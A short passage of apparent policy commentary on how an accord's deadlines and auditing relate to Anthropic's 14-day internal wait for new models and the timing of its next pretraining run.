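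But neither deadline limits what a company may do with a new model internally. An auditor hired under the Accord would have no reason to examine the 14-day wait unless Anthropic included it in the auditor's work. Anthropic has time to arrange this for its next generation of models. Their pretraining will not begin before January, so their first wait will almost certainly start after the standards are due. An improved version of an existing model could trigger the rule sooner.
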